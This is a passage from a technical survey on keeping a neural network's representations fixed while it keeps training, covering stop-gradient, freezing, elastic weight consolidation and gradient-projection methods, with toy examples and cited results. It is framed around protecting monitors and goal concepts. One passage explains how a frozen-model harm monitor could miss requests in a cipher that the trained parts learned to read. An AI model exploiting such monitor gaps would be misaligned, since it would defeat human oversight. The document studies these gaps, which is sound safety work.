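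The block is an operation called stop-gradient. It passes activations to the action module unchanged, but training treats them as constants. *FineART* (2026) states formally that this changes which weights receive a gradient but not what the model computes.

Unlike freezing, blocking one source of gradients doesn't limit how far the representation can move, because other losses can still change it. Suppose W in the two-unit network is the backbone, and the second output is the action module. With a stop-gradient between them, training the second output on q changes only that output's weights. But if the developers also train the original output to give 3 on q, that loss still reaches W, and one step raises the concept score on p from 1 to 1.25, the same as with no protection.

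Driess and colleagues therefore preserved a behaviour, following instructions, and did not try to hold any particular activation fixed. π₀, an earlier robot model, needed 7.5 times as many training steps as theirs to learn to clear a table. Predicting both kinds of action increased the computation needed for training by about 20 percent. Physical Intelligence, the company that developed the technique, has since used it in its π₀.₆ model, according to *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026).

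Driess and colleagues argue that blocking the gradient makes sense only if the backbone also learns to predict actions. Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, tested this by switching the action tokens and the gradient on and off separately. The figures show average progress through simulated driving routes and robot-arm tasks, in percent, when the backbone and action module trained together from the start:

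| System | Action tokens | Gradient blocked | Gradient allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Yes | 60.0 | 70.3 |
| Driving | No | 42.5 | 60.1 |
| Robot arm, π₀.₅ design | Yes | 19.5 | 30.7 |
| Robot arm, π₀.₅ design | No | 10.3 | 32.9 |
| Robot arm, MolmoAct2 design | Yes | 22.0 | 24.3 |
| Robot arm, MolmoAct2 design | No | 14.5 | 36.5 |

Blocking the gradient lowered performance the most without action tokens, when the backbone had no other way to learn about future actions. It also lowered performance with action tokens, except in a driving model whose backbone had trained alone for the first third of the run. That model scored about 65 percent whether or not the gradient was blocked afterwards. Hancock and colleagues trained each version only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

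They also found little evidence that blocking the gradient preserved more of the old ability. With action tokens, the driving models' written explanations of their decisions passed an automatic check 64.7 percent of the time with blocking and 64.9 percent without it. That is a narrow measure, and all the models kept training on images and text. Driess and colleagues had also found that such data could keep a model following instructions without blocking. Some of the retention credited to gradient blocking may therefore come from continued training on the old kind of data.

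The design of these systems is useful for stricter protection because information passes from the backbone to the action module at every layer, but never back. Freezing the backbone would therefore completely fix its activations for a given input. Sealing part of a transformer is difficult when frozen and trainable components share one residual stream, but here the action module has its own.

### When the old features are enough

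Freezing works well only when the old features already contain the information the new task needs. Suppose the two-unit network had a third input, x₃, which W ignores. The inputs (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) would then produce the same hidden values, 1 and 1. If the new task requires an output of 3 for the first input and 5 for the second, a new part that receives only the hidden values can't produce both, however large it is. It has to give the same output for each, and the best compromise is 4, which is wrong by 1 both times.

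In practice, the information is more often faint than absent. Suppose the second hidden unit includes 0.01 times x₃. The hidden values now differ by 0.01, and a new output with a weight of 200 could turn that into a difference of 2. But the same weight would turn random variation of 0.01 in that unit into an error of 2. A probe may detect a distinction that is still too weak to control a robot.

The same kind of features can be enough for one purpose but not for another. In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026), an agent using frozen features from DINOv2, an image encoder trained on unlabeled pictures, succeeded 72 percent of the time after a first change in visual appearance. An agent that learned its own features succeeded 52 percent of the time, and agents using two other frozen encoders succeeded at most 47 and 35 percent of the time.

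Yet Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, found that freezing a DINOv2 encoder lowered success on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, from 97.0 to 77.2 percent. An encoder that started with random weights and trained on the tasks did about as well as the frozen one, at 78.1 percent. LIBERO tests robots in situations like those in the demonstrations, so it rewards fitting the demonstrations closely. The other experiment changed what the agent saw, which rewards general features. Zhai and colleagues saw the same pattern when the unlocked encoder fitted its training data better but did worse elsewhere.

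Results also conflict over which part of a model can safely stay frozen. *VLM4VLA* (2026) reports that freezing the vision encoder lowered the scores of three models by 21 to 42 points on a simulated benchmark, while freezing the word embeddings made no noticeable difference. One model with 7 billion weights and a frozen vision encoder did worse than a fully trained related model with 3 billion. *MAPS* (2025) found that freezing the vision encoders generally helped, while freezing the language layers reduced performance on one benchmark nearly to zero. The two papers used different models, so neither result gives a rule for which layers to freeze.

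Even if a frozen model contains the right information, the new parts may not be able to extract it. In *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, Chand and Villa Floran (2026) adapted released robot models to the LIBERO benchmark with and without a frozen backbone. On long tasks, freezing cut the success rate of π₀.₅ from 98 to 47 percent and that of π₀ from 85 to 30 percent. The success rates of three recent versions of NVIDIA's GR00T changed by at most 6 percentage points.

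The likely reason is how the models first learned to control robots. The π models' backbones and action modules had been trained together, while GR00T's backbone had been kept largely frozen, so its action module had already learned to work with fixed features. GR00T's action modules are also about twice as large, and the families differ in their data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. But it shows that a frozen vision-language backbone can support good robot control, and that the failure Driess and colleagues saw is not inevitable. Developers who expect to freeze a representation later may do better to build the rest of the system around a frozen one from the start.

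Freezing can still be worthwhile when it lowers performance somewhat. *When to Switch* (2026) kept the backbone frozen in its main experiments because full training needed substantially more memory and computation, even though it would have raised average success from 33.0 to 38.9 percent.

### Distinctions the frozen model never made

If a new task depends on input information that the frozen model doesn't represent, developers can feed the raw input to the new parts, as progressive networks do. In the example with three inputs, adding 2x₃ to the new output gives the required 3 and 5 without changing W. The system can then learn anything its new parts can learn. But the new knowledge is stored outside the designated representation, and the concept score doesn't measure it.

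A monitor that relies on the frozen model will miss more as the rest of the system gains abilities. Suppose the monitor uses a frozen language model to score requests for harmfulness, and the new parts learn to decode a cipher that the frozen model cannot. A harmful request in that cipher would get a low score even though the frozen representation was perfectly preserved, and the system could decode the request and act on it.

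Where the frozen representation defines a goal, the gap affects what the system aims for. The V-JEPA 2 planner picks the actions whose predicted features are closest to those of the goal photograph. If the encoder gives the same features to an intact cup and a cracked one, the planner's objective does not penalize cracking the cup. A better predictor would not fix this, because it would predict the same features more accurately. It could make the problem worse, since a planner that can search further has more chances to find states that match the goal's features but differ from the goal in ways that people care about.

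Developers can also widen the model's knowledge before freezing it. *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (2026) trained vision-language models to answer questions relevant to robots, such as where an object is, then froze them and trained only an action module. Some of this preparation made the frozen features more useful for control, although performance remained limited. This approach also requires developers to guess which distinctions will matter, which is hardest for abilities nobody has seen yet.

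The remaining choice is to let the model itself keep learning. Developers can still run a frozen copy beside it, as Prasad and colleagues did for their rewards, but this requires computing both. The copy keeps scoring text or images by the old standard. But it doesn't receive the newer model's activations, so it can score only that model's outputs, using only the distinctions the copy already makes.

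## Elastic weight consolidation and other penalties on important weights

Developers who want the whole model to keep learning can let every weight change but penalize changes to the important ones. The best-known method of this kind is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more to the old task.

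### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

The derivation treats training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. If θ stands for all the weights, D_A for the old task's data and D_B for the new task's, Bayes' rule gives:

log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) + constant

The first term on the right is minus the loss on the new task. The second comes from the old posterior, the probability of each setting of the weights given the old data. The old posterior contains everything the old data can contribute, so if developers knew it exactly, they could delete the old data and still train as if they had the data for both tasks.

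Nobody can compute this posterior for a large network, so EWC approximates it with a Gaussian centred on θ*, the weights at the end of the old training. Huszár (2017) sets out the steps in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*. Since θ* is a minimum of the old loss, the slope there is zero and the loss nearby is approximately quadratic, which gives the Gaussian its form. The second derivatives of the loss determine how steeply it rises. If the network predicts the old data almost perfectly, they are roughly N times the Fisher information, where N is the number of old examples.

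The full Fisher matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, or 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights. EWC keeps only the diagonal, which has one number per weight:

Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(y | x, θ*) / ∂θᵢ)²

Training on the new task then minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

where λ takes the place of N and sets how much the old task counts against the new one.

Strictly, the average in Fᵢ is over old inputs x and, for each x, answers y drawn from the model's own predictions. Some programs use the correct answers instead, and *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (2026) points out that both versions are called "Fisher". Using the correct answers can remove the protection. In the two-unit network, the output on p is 1. If the correct answer is also 1, the error is zero, so every gradient is zero and no weight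 is counted as important. If the answers are drawn from a bell curve of variance 1 around the output, F is 1 for the two weights that multiply x₁ and 0 for the other two.

*World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reports an example of this failure. When the researchers computed the importances after training had converged, the penalty was about a ten-thousandth of the ordinary loss and had no effect, so they computed them partway through training instead. Even the strict version of the importances shrinks towards zero when a classifier is almost certain of its answers. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) proposes reversing the sign of the classifier's raw scores while computing importance, which keeps the gradients large.

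### Digits and Atari games

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each task shuffled the pixels of all the images in its own fixed order, so the network had to learn to recognise the digits again. With ordinary training, its accuracy on the first task fell quickly as it trained on the second. Penalising changes to every weight equally preserved more of the first task but left the network too little freedom to learn the second properly. With EWC, the network learned the new tasks and stayed accurate on the old ones.

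They then trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, returning to each game several times. Each game counted for at most 1 point, for playing at human level or better, so the maximum total was 10. The total stayed below 1 without the penalty, whereas agents trained with it learned to play several games but still scored lower than ten separately trained networks. The penalty for a game applied only after 20 million frames of play. The agents also had a few weights reserved for each game and a store of recent experience from each, so the shared weights did not have to hold everything the agents learned.

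In a replication, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) confirmed that EWC reduces forgetting on the shuffled digits but slightly worsens performance on later tasks. They could not match the original accuracy, possibly because they searched less extensively for good settings. Over ten shuffled tasks, EWC was clearly better than ordinary training only on the first task. Its advantage was larger when each task rotated the digits by a different angle, which caused more forgetting.

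EWC has done worse on harder tests. McCaffary cites experiments by Kemker and colleagues in which it failed to learn new classes added one after another. In Mobahi and Bartlett's transfer from photographs to house numbers, EWC retained no more than training without protection.

### Use in language models

Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, applied EWC to all 2 billion weights of a Google model while training it on Lithuanian web pages. They computed importance on MMLU, a set of English exam questions. EWC reduced the loss of English performance on all seven benchmarks, and Lithuanian scores improved on five. The web pages contained little mathematics, and without the penalty the model lost much of its ability to solve school-level maths problems. With λ above about a million, it kept that ability.

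They tried values of λ from 0 to 10¹². At the highest values, accuracy in both languages was close to the original model's, which suggests that training had hardly changed the model. The trained model's Lithuanian answers also tended to become less fluent as λ rose. The useful range of λ was wide, but developers would have to find it by trial for each model and dataset. One of the seven benchmarks was MMLU itself, so good retention on it is weaker evidence than good retention on the other six.

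Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, used EWC as a baseline when training TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on medical text. Here forgetting is the average fall on five general tests and learning is the average gain on two medical ones, both in percentage points:

| Method | Forgetting | Learning |
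|---|---|---|
| Random medical documents, no protection | 3.5 | +0.2 |
| The same with EWC | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| Mixing in general text | 0.9 | −2.6 |
| Documents chosen with Fisher information | 0.4 | +5.5 |

Zhao and colleagues write that EWC reduces forgetting but severely impairs learning. However, the first two rows differ by 0.6 points, well within the 2 to 4 point margins of error on the medical tests. The choice of documents mattered a great deal. Their method favours documents whose gradients add something new, and measures this separately in the directions to which the old model is sensitive and in those to which it is not. It did better than penalising the weights, both at reducing forgetting and at learning.

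### Two other measures of importance

*Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (Zenke, Poole and Ganguli, 2017) introduces a method that measures each weight's importance while the network is learning the old task. At every step, the method multiplies the change in each weight by that weight's gradient to get the weight's share of the change in loss. It adds up these shares over training to get the weight's total contribution to the fall in loss, then divides that total by the squared distance the weight moved plus a small constant, which prevents division by zero.

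The division matters because a weight that starts far from its final value can reduce the loss a lot just by moving a long way. Suppose the old loss is 2θ² and the weight goes from 1 to 0. The loss falls by 2 and the squared distance is 1, so the importance is 2. If the weight starts from 3 instead, the loss falls by 18 and the squared distance is 9, so the importance is again 2. The resulting penalty, 2θ², matches the old loss exactly. In real networks the match is only approximate, but on ten shuffled-digit tasks the method did about as well as EWC.

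Synaptic Intelligence is awkward to use on an existing model because it has to calculate the importance of weights during the original training. *Memory Aware Synapses* (Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues, 2017) adds that if the calculation starts from a pretrained network, it underrates weights the network relies on if they were already near their final values.

Memory Aware Synapses can start from any trained network. For each weight, it measures how much the network's output would change if the weight changed slightly, and averages the size of this gradient over a set of inputs. It needs no labels, and the gradient doesn't vanish when the network's answers are right. On a sequence of eight image-recognition tasks, its average forgetting was 0.49 percent.

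The three measures often agree. Kutalev (2022), in *Correlation of the importances of neural network weights calculated by modern methods*, computed all three on the same network as it learned ten shuffled-digit tasks and found correlations above 0.75 between every pair. But a fourth measure, based on how much signal passes through a weight, protected old tasks about as well, even though its correlation with the others was negative in the output layer. Either many different rankings of the weights work well enough, or the shuffled-digit tasks are too easy to show which rankings work better.

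### More than two rounds of training

Kirkpatrick and colleagues add a new penalty after each task, centred on the weights at that moment. Huszár shows that this counts the earlier tasks more than once. For example, if a single weight has an old loss of ½θ² and a second task has a loss of ½(θ − 1)², the weight settles at 0.5 after both tasks, which is the best compromise. The method then adds a penalty centred on 0.5 to the one centred on 0. Their sum is lowest at 0.25, so the weight drifts back towards the first task even if the third task does not affect it.

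Huszár's correction keeps a single penalty, centred on the latest weights, with a strength equal to the sum of all the importances so far. In the example, this penalty would hold the weight at 0.5. He notes that tuning λ for each task can hide the bias in experiments.

The correction is right for preserving every task. To protect a single chosen representation, however, the penalty should stay centred on the original weights. If developers move the centre after every round, each round's small error becomes part of the next round's starting point. A shift of 0.02 in the score per round would add up to 0.2 after ten rounds, but the penalty would never apply to more than the latest 0.02.

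### Aiming the penalty at one concept

To protect a concept score s instead of a whole task, developers can replace the gradient of the task's log probability with the gradient of the score:

Gᵢ = average of (∂s / ∂θᵢ)²

This penalty is simpler to derive than EWC's. A small change in the weights changes the score by about the sum of each weight's gradient times its change. Squaring this sum and ignoring the cross terms gives Σ Gᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)².

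In the two-unit network, the score on p is the top-left weight times 1 plus the top-right weight times 0. Only the top-left weight has any importance. The first step of training on q is nevertheless the same as the unprotected step, because the penalty has no slope at the old weights, and the score on p rises to 1.25. After that, the penalty pulls the top-left weight back while the other three take over its share of the work. Training converges to

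W = [1, 1/3; 1/3, 4/3]

The output on q is 3 and the score on p is back to 1. But the score on q has risen from 1 to 4/3, because the penalty covers only p. If developers compute importance on both p and q, the top-right weight gets an importance of 0.5. Both weights in the top row then return to their old values, and the score equals x₁ on every input, as if the row had been frozen.

Unlike freezing a single layer, this penalty also limits input drift, because the gradient of the score runs back through every earlier layer and gives importance to weights there that could alter the score. Weights that act only after the concept, or alongside it, have no importance, so the penalty does not discourage the network from bypassing the concept. For example, the second row of W could become (−1, 1) without increasing the penalty. Someone protecting a goal concept would need a second penalty for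 the behaviour.

An experiment by Aljundi and colleagues suggests that protecting a narrower target lets a network learn new tasks better. They trained a network on eight tasks, starting with flower recognition, but computed the importance of weights only on images of one flower species. At the end, accuracy had fallen by 2 percent on that species and by 8 percent on flowers as a whole. Accuracy on the last task was 84 percent, compared with 69 percent when they protected everything. They got similar results with two other species.

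Their usual shortcut would be a mistake for a concept score, though. To avoid computing a gradient for each output, they use the gradient of the sum of the squared outputs. For a score s, the gradient of s² is 2s times the gradient of s, so it is zero wherever the score is zero. On the input (0, 1), the concept score is 0, so the shortcut gives the top-right weight no importance, even though raising that weight would make the score positive. A monitor protected this way could start flagging harmless inputs that it used to score at zero.

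### Where the penalty misjudges harm

Keeping only the diagonal treats each weight as if it acted alone. The score on q is the sum of two weights, w₁ + w₂. If one rises by 1 and the other falls by 1, the score does not change, but the diagonal penalty is 2 (leaving out the factor λ/2). If both rise by 1, the score rises by 2, so its squared change is 4, but the penalty is still 2.

The full matrix gets both of these right. It fails when the score is not a simple sum, as happens whenever a signal passes through two trainable layers. The last two rows of this table use a score of w₁ × w₂, with both weights starting at 1:

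| Score | Change in weights | True squared change | Full matrix | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ + w₂ | +1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| w₁ + w₂ | +1, +1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| w₁ × w₂ | +1, −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| w₁ × w₂ | +1, +1 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

The error from the diagonal approximation grows with the number of weights that move together. If a score is the sum of 100 weights and each rises by 0.01, the score rises by 1, but the diagonal penalty is only 0.01. Training could therefore shift a concept in a large model a long way through tiny changes to many weights.

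Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a related weakness in an agent trained on one Atari game. They added random noise to its weights in directions that, according to the Fisher information, should not affect the output at all. This harmed the agent's play as much as noise that was merely weaker on the important weights. They concluded that EWC overestimates the certainty that some weights are unimportant, and that this was probably its main limitation.

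### Are there good solutions nearby?

All these penalties rely on an approximation around the old weights, so they are least reliable when the weights have moved far. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that the weights may not need to move far, because a network with many more weights than it needs has many equally good settings for any task, and one of them is likely to be close to the old weights. In the two-unit network, for example, the four weights have only one new requirement to meet, so the network can learn the task perfectly while the protected weight returns to exactly 1.

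If the new task can only be learned through the protected weight, the penalty produces a compromise. Suppose the top-left weight were the only one that could train. With λ = 9, it would rise by 0.1, so the score on p would be wrong by 0.1 and the output on q would reach only 2.1 instead of 3. A smaller λ would bring the output closer to 3 but increase the error in the score.

Such conflicts become more common as protected tasks accumulate. *NORACL* (2026) derives that, when a network of fixed size is trained with EWC, the share of a new task's information it can store falls as a power of the number of tasks. If a weight matters equally to every task, the first new task moves it halfway to the best value for that task, but the tenth moves it only an eleventh of the way. Protecting a single concept avoids most of this accumulation because the concept's importance values do not grow with each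 round.

The best evidence on distance comes from Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. They fine-tuned language models with 60 million weights on computer code and compared the actual increase in the original loss with the increase predicted by a quadratic approximation. The approximation used the full matrix of second derivatives, so its errors did not come from ignoring interactions between weights. It was accurate for gentle fine-tuning, but it usually overestimated the increase, and did so more at higher learning rates and for models with longer pretraining.

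On average, then, this kind of penalty is more likely to block harmless changes than to miss harmful ones, which supports the idea that good solutions lie nearby. It also means that a λ suited to light fine-tuning may restrict a model more than necessary during heavier training. But Watts and colleagues measured the average loss over general text, and a concept that appears in one document in a million could be ruined without visibly changing that average.

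They also found that training can make nearby solutions easier to reach. They pretrained some models with a method that searches for weights where small changes do little damage. When these models were fine-tuned on code to the same level as ordinary ones, their original loss rose by 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary models. EWC during fine-tuning also worked better on these models. In a model with 1 billion weights, using the pretraining method only late in training reduced forgetting by 31 percent after fine-tuning on mathematics but did not help after fine-tuning on music.

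However, ordinary models became more fragile the longer they were pretrained, so a more capable model can't necessarily be changed more without harm. A solution to the new task may also fail to preserve the concept's role even if it is close to the original weights. A penalty on distance alone would barely have penalized the tiny weight changes that made GPT-2 less toxic in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

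## Updates kept orthogonal to protected inputs

EWC penalizes harmful changes to the weights, but a new task can still cause them if its gradient outweighs the penalty. Projection methods instead remove the harmful part of every update before applying it. The remaining part is orthogonal, or at right angles, to the removed part.

*Learning in the Null Space* (Pham, Vepakomma and Horváth, 2026) divides these methods into those that use gradients and those that use the inputs to each layer. Gradient-based methods protect a network's outputs approximately, and only while the weights stay near their old values. Input-based methods can protect the network's activations exactly, however far the weights move, but they usually leave less room for learning.

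### Protecting outputs with stored gradients

Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, introduced the gradient version, known as OGD. Once the network has learned a task, they compute the gradient of its output on each of a sample of old inputs. Each gradient has one number per weight and gives the direction in which the output changes fastest. In later training, they take the gradient g of the new loss and subtract its component along every stored direction v:

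g̃ = g − Σ (g·v / v·v) v

The method first makes the stored directions orthogonal to one another so that the subtractions don't interfere with each other. A small enough step along −g̃ hardly changes the old outputs, and it still lowers the new loss unless g̃ is zero.

The same method can protect a concept score. In the two-unit network, the gradient of the score on p is (1, 0, 0, 0), with the four weights listed row by row. The new task's gradient is (−1, −1, −1, −1), and projection changes it to (0, −1, −1, −1). Training then reaches the same weights as it did with the penalty on this score, but the score on p stays constant throughout.

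Protection is exact here only because the score is a sum of weights. Suppose the score is w₁ × w₂, with both weights starting at 1. Its gradient is (1, 1), so OGD allows the weights to move by equal amounts in opposite directions. If each moves by 0.1, the score falls from 1 to 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and if each moves by 0.5, it falls to 0.75. Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, prove that, in general, projection removes the damage proportional to the step size but leaves damage proportional to the square of the step size.

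Taking smaller steps doesn't solve this, because fifty steps of 0.01 in the same direction also bring the score to 0.75. By then the true gradient is (0.5, 1.5), but OGD still uses the one it stored at the start. Farajtabar and colleagues had to rely on stored gradients because they assumed the old data were gone. Someone protecting a single concept could keep the inputs and recompute their gradients from time to time. *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (Abbana Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama, 2020) proves that OGD resists forgetting in an idealised network whose gradients stay the same throughout training, and identifies changes in the gradients as an important limit in practice.

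After a network had learned five shuffled-digit tasks in a row, its accuracy on the first was 79.5 percent with orthogonal gradient descent (OGD), 64.5 percent with elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and 60.6 percent with ordinary training. Accuracy on the last task was about the same for all three. But OGD did worse at high learning rates, and every method Farajtabar and colleagues tested failed badly when tasks were very different, such as when digits were rotated by more than 90 degrees.

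OGD can also protect earlier learning so strongly that the network learns later tasks poorly. Singh and colleagues trained a network to recognise digits in five groups, one after another. OGD kept 99.9 percent accuracy on the first group but reached only 42.7 percent on the last, where ordinary training reached 91.0 percent. Farajtabar and colleagues had reported about 99 percent on both. They gave each group its own output layer and trained for five passes through the data, while Singh and colleagues trained for two passes and used momentum, so OGD's results depend heavily on the setup.

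Storage is the other difficulty. Farajtabar and colleagues kept 200 gradients per task, each with one number per weight. For a model with a billion weights, at two bytes per number, that would take 400 gigabytes for each task.

### Protecting activations with stored layer inputs

Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, avoid storing gradients by using the fact that a layer's weight gradients are built from its inputs. For a layer y = Wx, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is δxᵀ, where δ is the error at the layer's outputs, so every row of the gradient is a multiple of the input x. Training on one input can therefore change the layer's response to another only if the two inputs have a nonzero dot product.

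Saha and colleagues' method, GPM, aims to make each layer's update ΔW satisfy ΔWx = 0 for every stored input x. Each row of ΔW must therefore lie in the null space of the stored inputs, which is the set of directions orthogonal to all of them. To find this space, they run a sample of old examples through the network and collect the inputs to each layer. They then use singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a set of vectors, to get k orthogonal directions that span these inputs. With those directions as the columns of a matrix M, GPM replaces each gradient G with G − GMMᵀ.

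If the condition holds at every layer, the stored activations stay exactly the same throughout the network. The proof goes layer by layer:

1. The first layer receives the stored example itself, which training cannot change. Its update gives zero on that example, so its activations stay the same.
2. The second layer therefore receives exactly the input that the developers stored for it. Its update gives zero on that input too, so its activations also stay the same.
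3. The same argument applies to each later layer in turn.

This argument does not require the updates to be small. It resembles Mobahi and Bartlett's proof for a sealed core, which covers a few neurons on every input, but it applies to all neurons and only a few inputs.

Under exact projection, a transformer's components can keep sharing one residual stream, because each component adds the same output to it on a stored prompt as before the update. But attention can make the designated representation depend on many words in the prompt, so developers must protect the layer inputs at all of those words.

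In the two-unit network, projecting away from p leaves only the second column of W free. Each entry in it rises by 0.5, which gives the same weights as Aguilar's drift-value would when calibrated on p:

W = [1, 0.5; 0, 1.5]

The score on p again stays at 1, while the score on q, which was not protected, rises to 1.5. If the new task had used p itself, for example by requiring an output of 3 on p, projection would have removed the whole gradient and the network could not have learned anything.

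Projection has the same effect as freezing a column here only because p lies along a coordinate axis. If the stored input were (1, 1), every weight could still change, as long as the two changes in each row added up to zero.

GPM needs far less storage than OGD, about 400 times less on shuffled digits. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) avoids the need to keep the layer inputs. If X is the table of inputs, the matrix XᵀX has the same null space as X, so the method adds up these matrices as tasks arrive. The sum takes d² numbers for a layer with d inputs, however many examples it protects.

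Saha and colleagues tested GPM on ten tasks of ten image classes each. GPM ended with an average accuracy of 72.5 percent and no measurable forgetting. EWC reached 68.8 percent and took nearly twice as long to train. A network trained on all the tasks at once reached 79.6 percent.

### What makes the protection approximate

The proof requires the protected directions to contain the stored inputs completely. *Stabilizing the Modality Gap* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found this impractical in CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text. CLIP's activations extend at least slightly in nearly every direction, so exact protection would leave almost nothing free to train. Practical methods therefore protect only the directions that hold most of the activations' energy (their total squared length). Saha and colleagues protected enough directions to hold at least 95 percent of it.

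Suppose the stored inputs are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), both with a concept score of 1. The direction (1, 0) holds 99 percent of their energy. If developers protect only that direction, training on q changes the two scores to 1.05 and 0.95. A concept that is rare or faint in the stored data could lie mostly in the discarded 1 percent, and its scores could then change much more. Computing the protected directions from examples chosen for that concept would reduce this risk.

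Pham and colleagues derive a limit on how much a layer's output can change for any stored input. The limit is the product of the cut-off for discarding directions, the overall size of the stored inputs, and the size of the update. It grows as the weights move further, so long training weakens the guarantee.

Small errors also spread to later layers. When the first layer's output shifts, the second layer's input no longer matches the one that was stored. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) makes the same point about AlphaEdit, a method for editing facts in language models that projects each update to be orthogonal to the protected layer inputs. The constraint holds for those inputs as they were originally, but they drift as training continues.

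One way to limit the drift is to train only a small part of the model and freeze the part beneath it. *Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning* (Hu and Zhou, 2026) applies projection to the module that passes image features to a language model. The image encoder beneath it stays frozen, so the inputs to the module's first layer can't drift.

Biases need separate treatment. A bias is a number that a unit adds regardless of its input, so raising the concept unit's bias by 0.25 would raise the score on p to 1.25 even though ΔWp is zero. Saha and colleagues used networks without biases and kept the settings of the normalisation steps fixed after the first task. Peng and colleagues froze the biases. Developers could also treat each bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, and include that input in the constraint.

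The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates, can undo the projection too. Saha and colleagues used plain gradient descent, but Adam, a common choice for language models, divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. Suppose the stored input is (1, 2), so a row of weights may change only in proportion to (2, −1). Adam's first step makes the two changes equal in size, in proportion to (1, −1), which changes the response to (1, 2). Momentum can reintroduce gradients from before the constraint applied. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step, lowers the score on p directly.

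Projecting the finished update avoids all three problems. *FOGO* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) therefore subtracts the protected directions from the update a second time, just before changing the weights. Pham and colleagues write the update as a product UV, where U holds the allowed directions, and train only V, so the update stays within those directions with any optimiser.

A mistake in this method can remove almost all of the protection. *ONG* (Yadav, Mendoza and Korrapati, 2025) tried to speed up OGD by rescaling all its gradients with the inverse of the Fisher information. Average forgetting over 15 shuffled-digit tasks rose from 4.2 to 58.7 percentage points. The likely reason is that *ONG* rescaled the stored gradients too. This made the updates orthogonal to the rescaled gradients instead of the original ones, which determine how the old outputs change.

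Some methods relax the constraint on purpose. *Visual Prompt Tuning in Null Space for Continual Learning* (2024) adds a fraction of the identity matrix to its projection, so the update keeps a chosen share of the gradient component that the projection would otherwise remove.

### How much room is left

Each unit in a layer with d inputs has a row of d weights. If developers protect k linearly independent input directions, each row can change in only d − k directions. Protecting another input reduces this number by one, unless that input is a linear combination of those already protected.

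Saha and colleagues recorded how this happened in a small network as it learned ten shuffled-digit tasks. Its first layer had 784 inputs and its second had 100:

| Tasks protected | Free directions, first layer | Free directions, second layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 703 | 40 |
| 2 | 632 | 18 |
| 3 | 562 | 7 |
| 6 | 394 | 0 |
| 10 | 241 | 0 |

The first task used 81 directions in the first layer, but the tenth added only 31, because the directions from earlier tasks already covered much of what it needed. After six tasks, the second layer could no longer change. The network kept learning through its other layers and reached an average accuracy of 93.9 percent, compared with 96.7 percent for training on all the tasks together. Dissimilar tasks use up the available directions faster. After five unrelated image datasets, 78 percent of another network's gradient space was closed to further updates.

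The remaining directions help only if the new inputs have components along them. Suppose p is protected and the new task asks for an output 1 higher on (1, 0.1). Only the second column of W can change, and its effect on this input is divided by ten. Both entries in the column would have to rise by 5, raising the score on q from 1 to 6. A new task whose inputs closely resemble the protected ones can therefore cause large changes on other inputs.

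Language models run out of free directions sooner because every token gives each layer a separate input. A layer with 4,096 input dimensions has none left after 4,096 tokens with linearly independent inputs, which is only a few pages of text. Developers who want to protect a varied set of prompts must therefore leave some directions unprotected. Nguyen and colleagues cap the protected directions at half the width of each layer, which guarantees room for learning but may leave some old inputs unprotected.

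Protecting one concept restricts learning less than protecting whole tasks. Developers need to store only the inputs on which the concept's score matters, and they can leave the layers above the concept unconstrained. In the concept's own layer, they need to fix only the score. For a layer with 1,000 outputs and 50 independent stored inputs, fixing every activation imposes 50,000 conditions on the weights, while fixing one score imposes 50. For exact protection, developers must still fix every activation in the layers below on the stored inputs.

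In the two-unit network, this means constraining only the first row of W, which gives the same weights as OGD. The score on q rises to 4/3 instead of 1.5, but the output on p also rises from 1 to 4/3, so constraining only this row suits a monitor better than a goal concept.

OGD leaves even more room for learning, since each protected score rules out only one direction in the space of all the weights. A billion-weight model with 1,000 protected scores would still have nearly a billion directions left. However, the protection is only approximate, and storing the gradients would take 2 terabytes.

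### Tests on vision-language and language models

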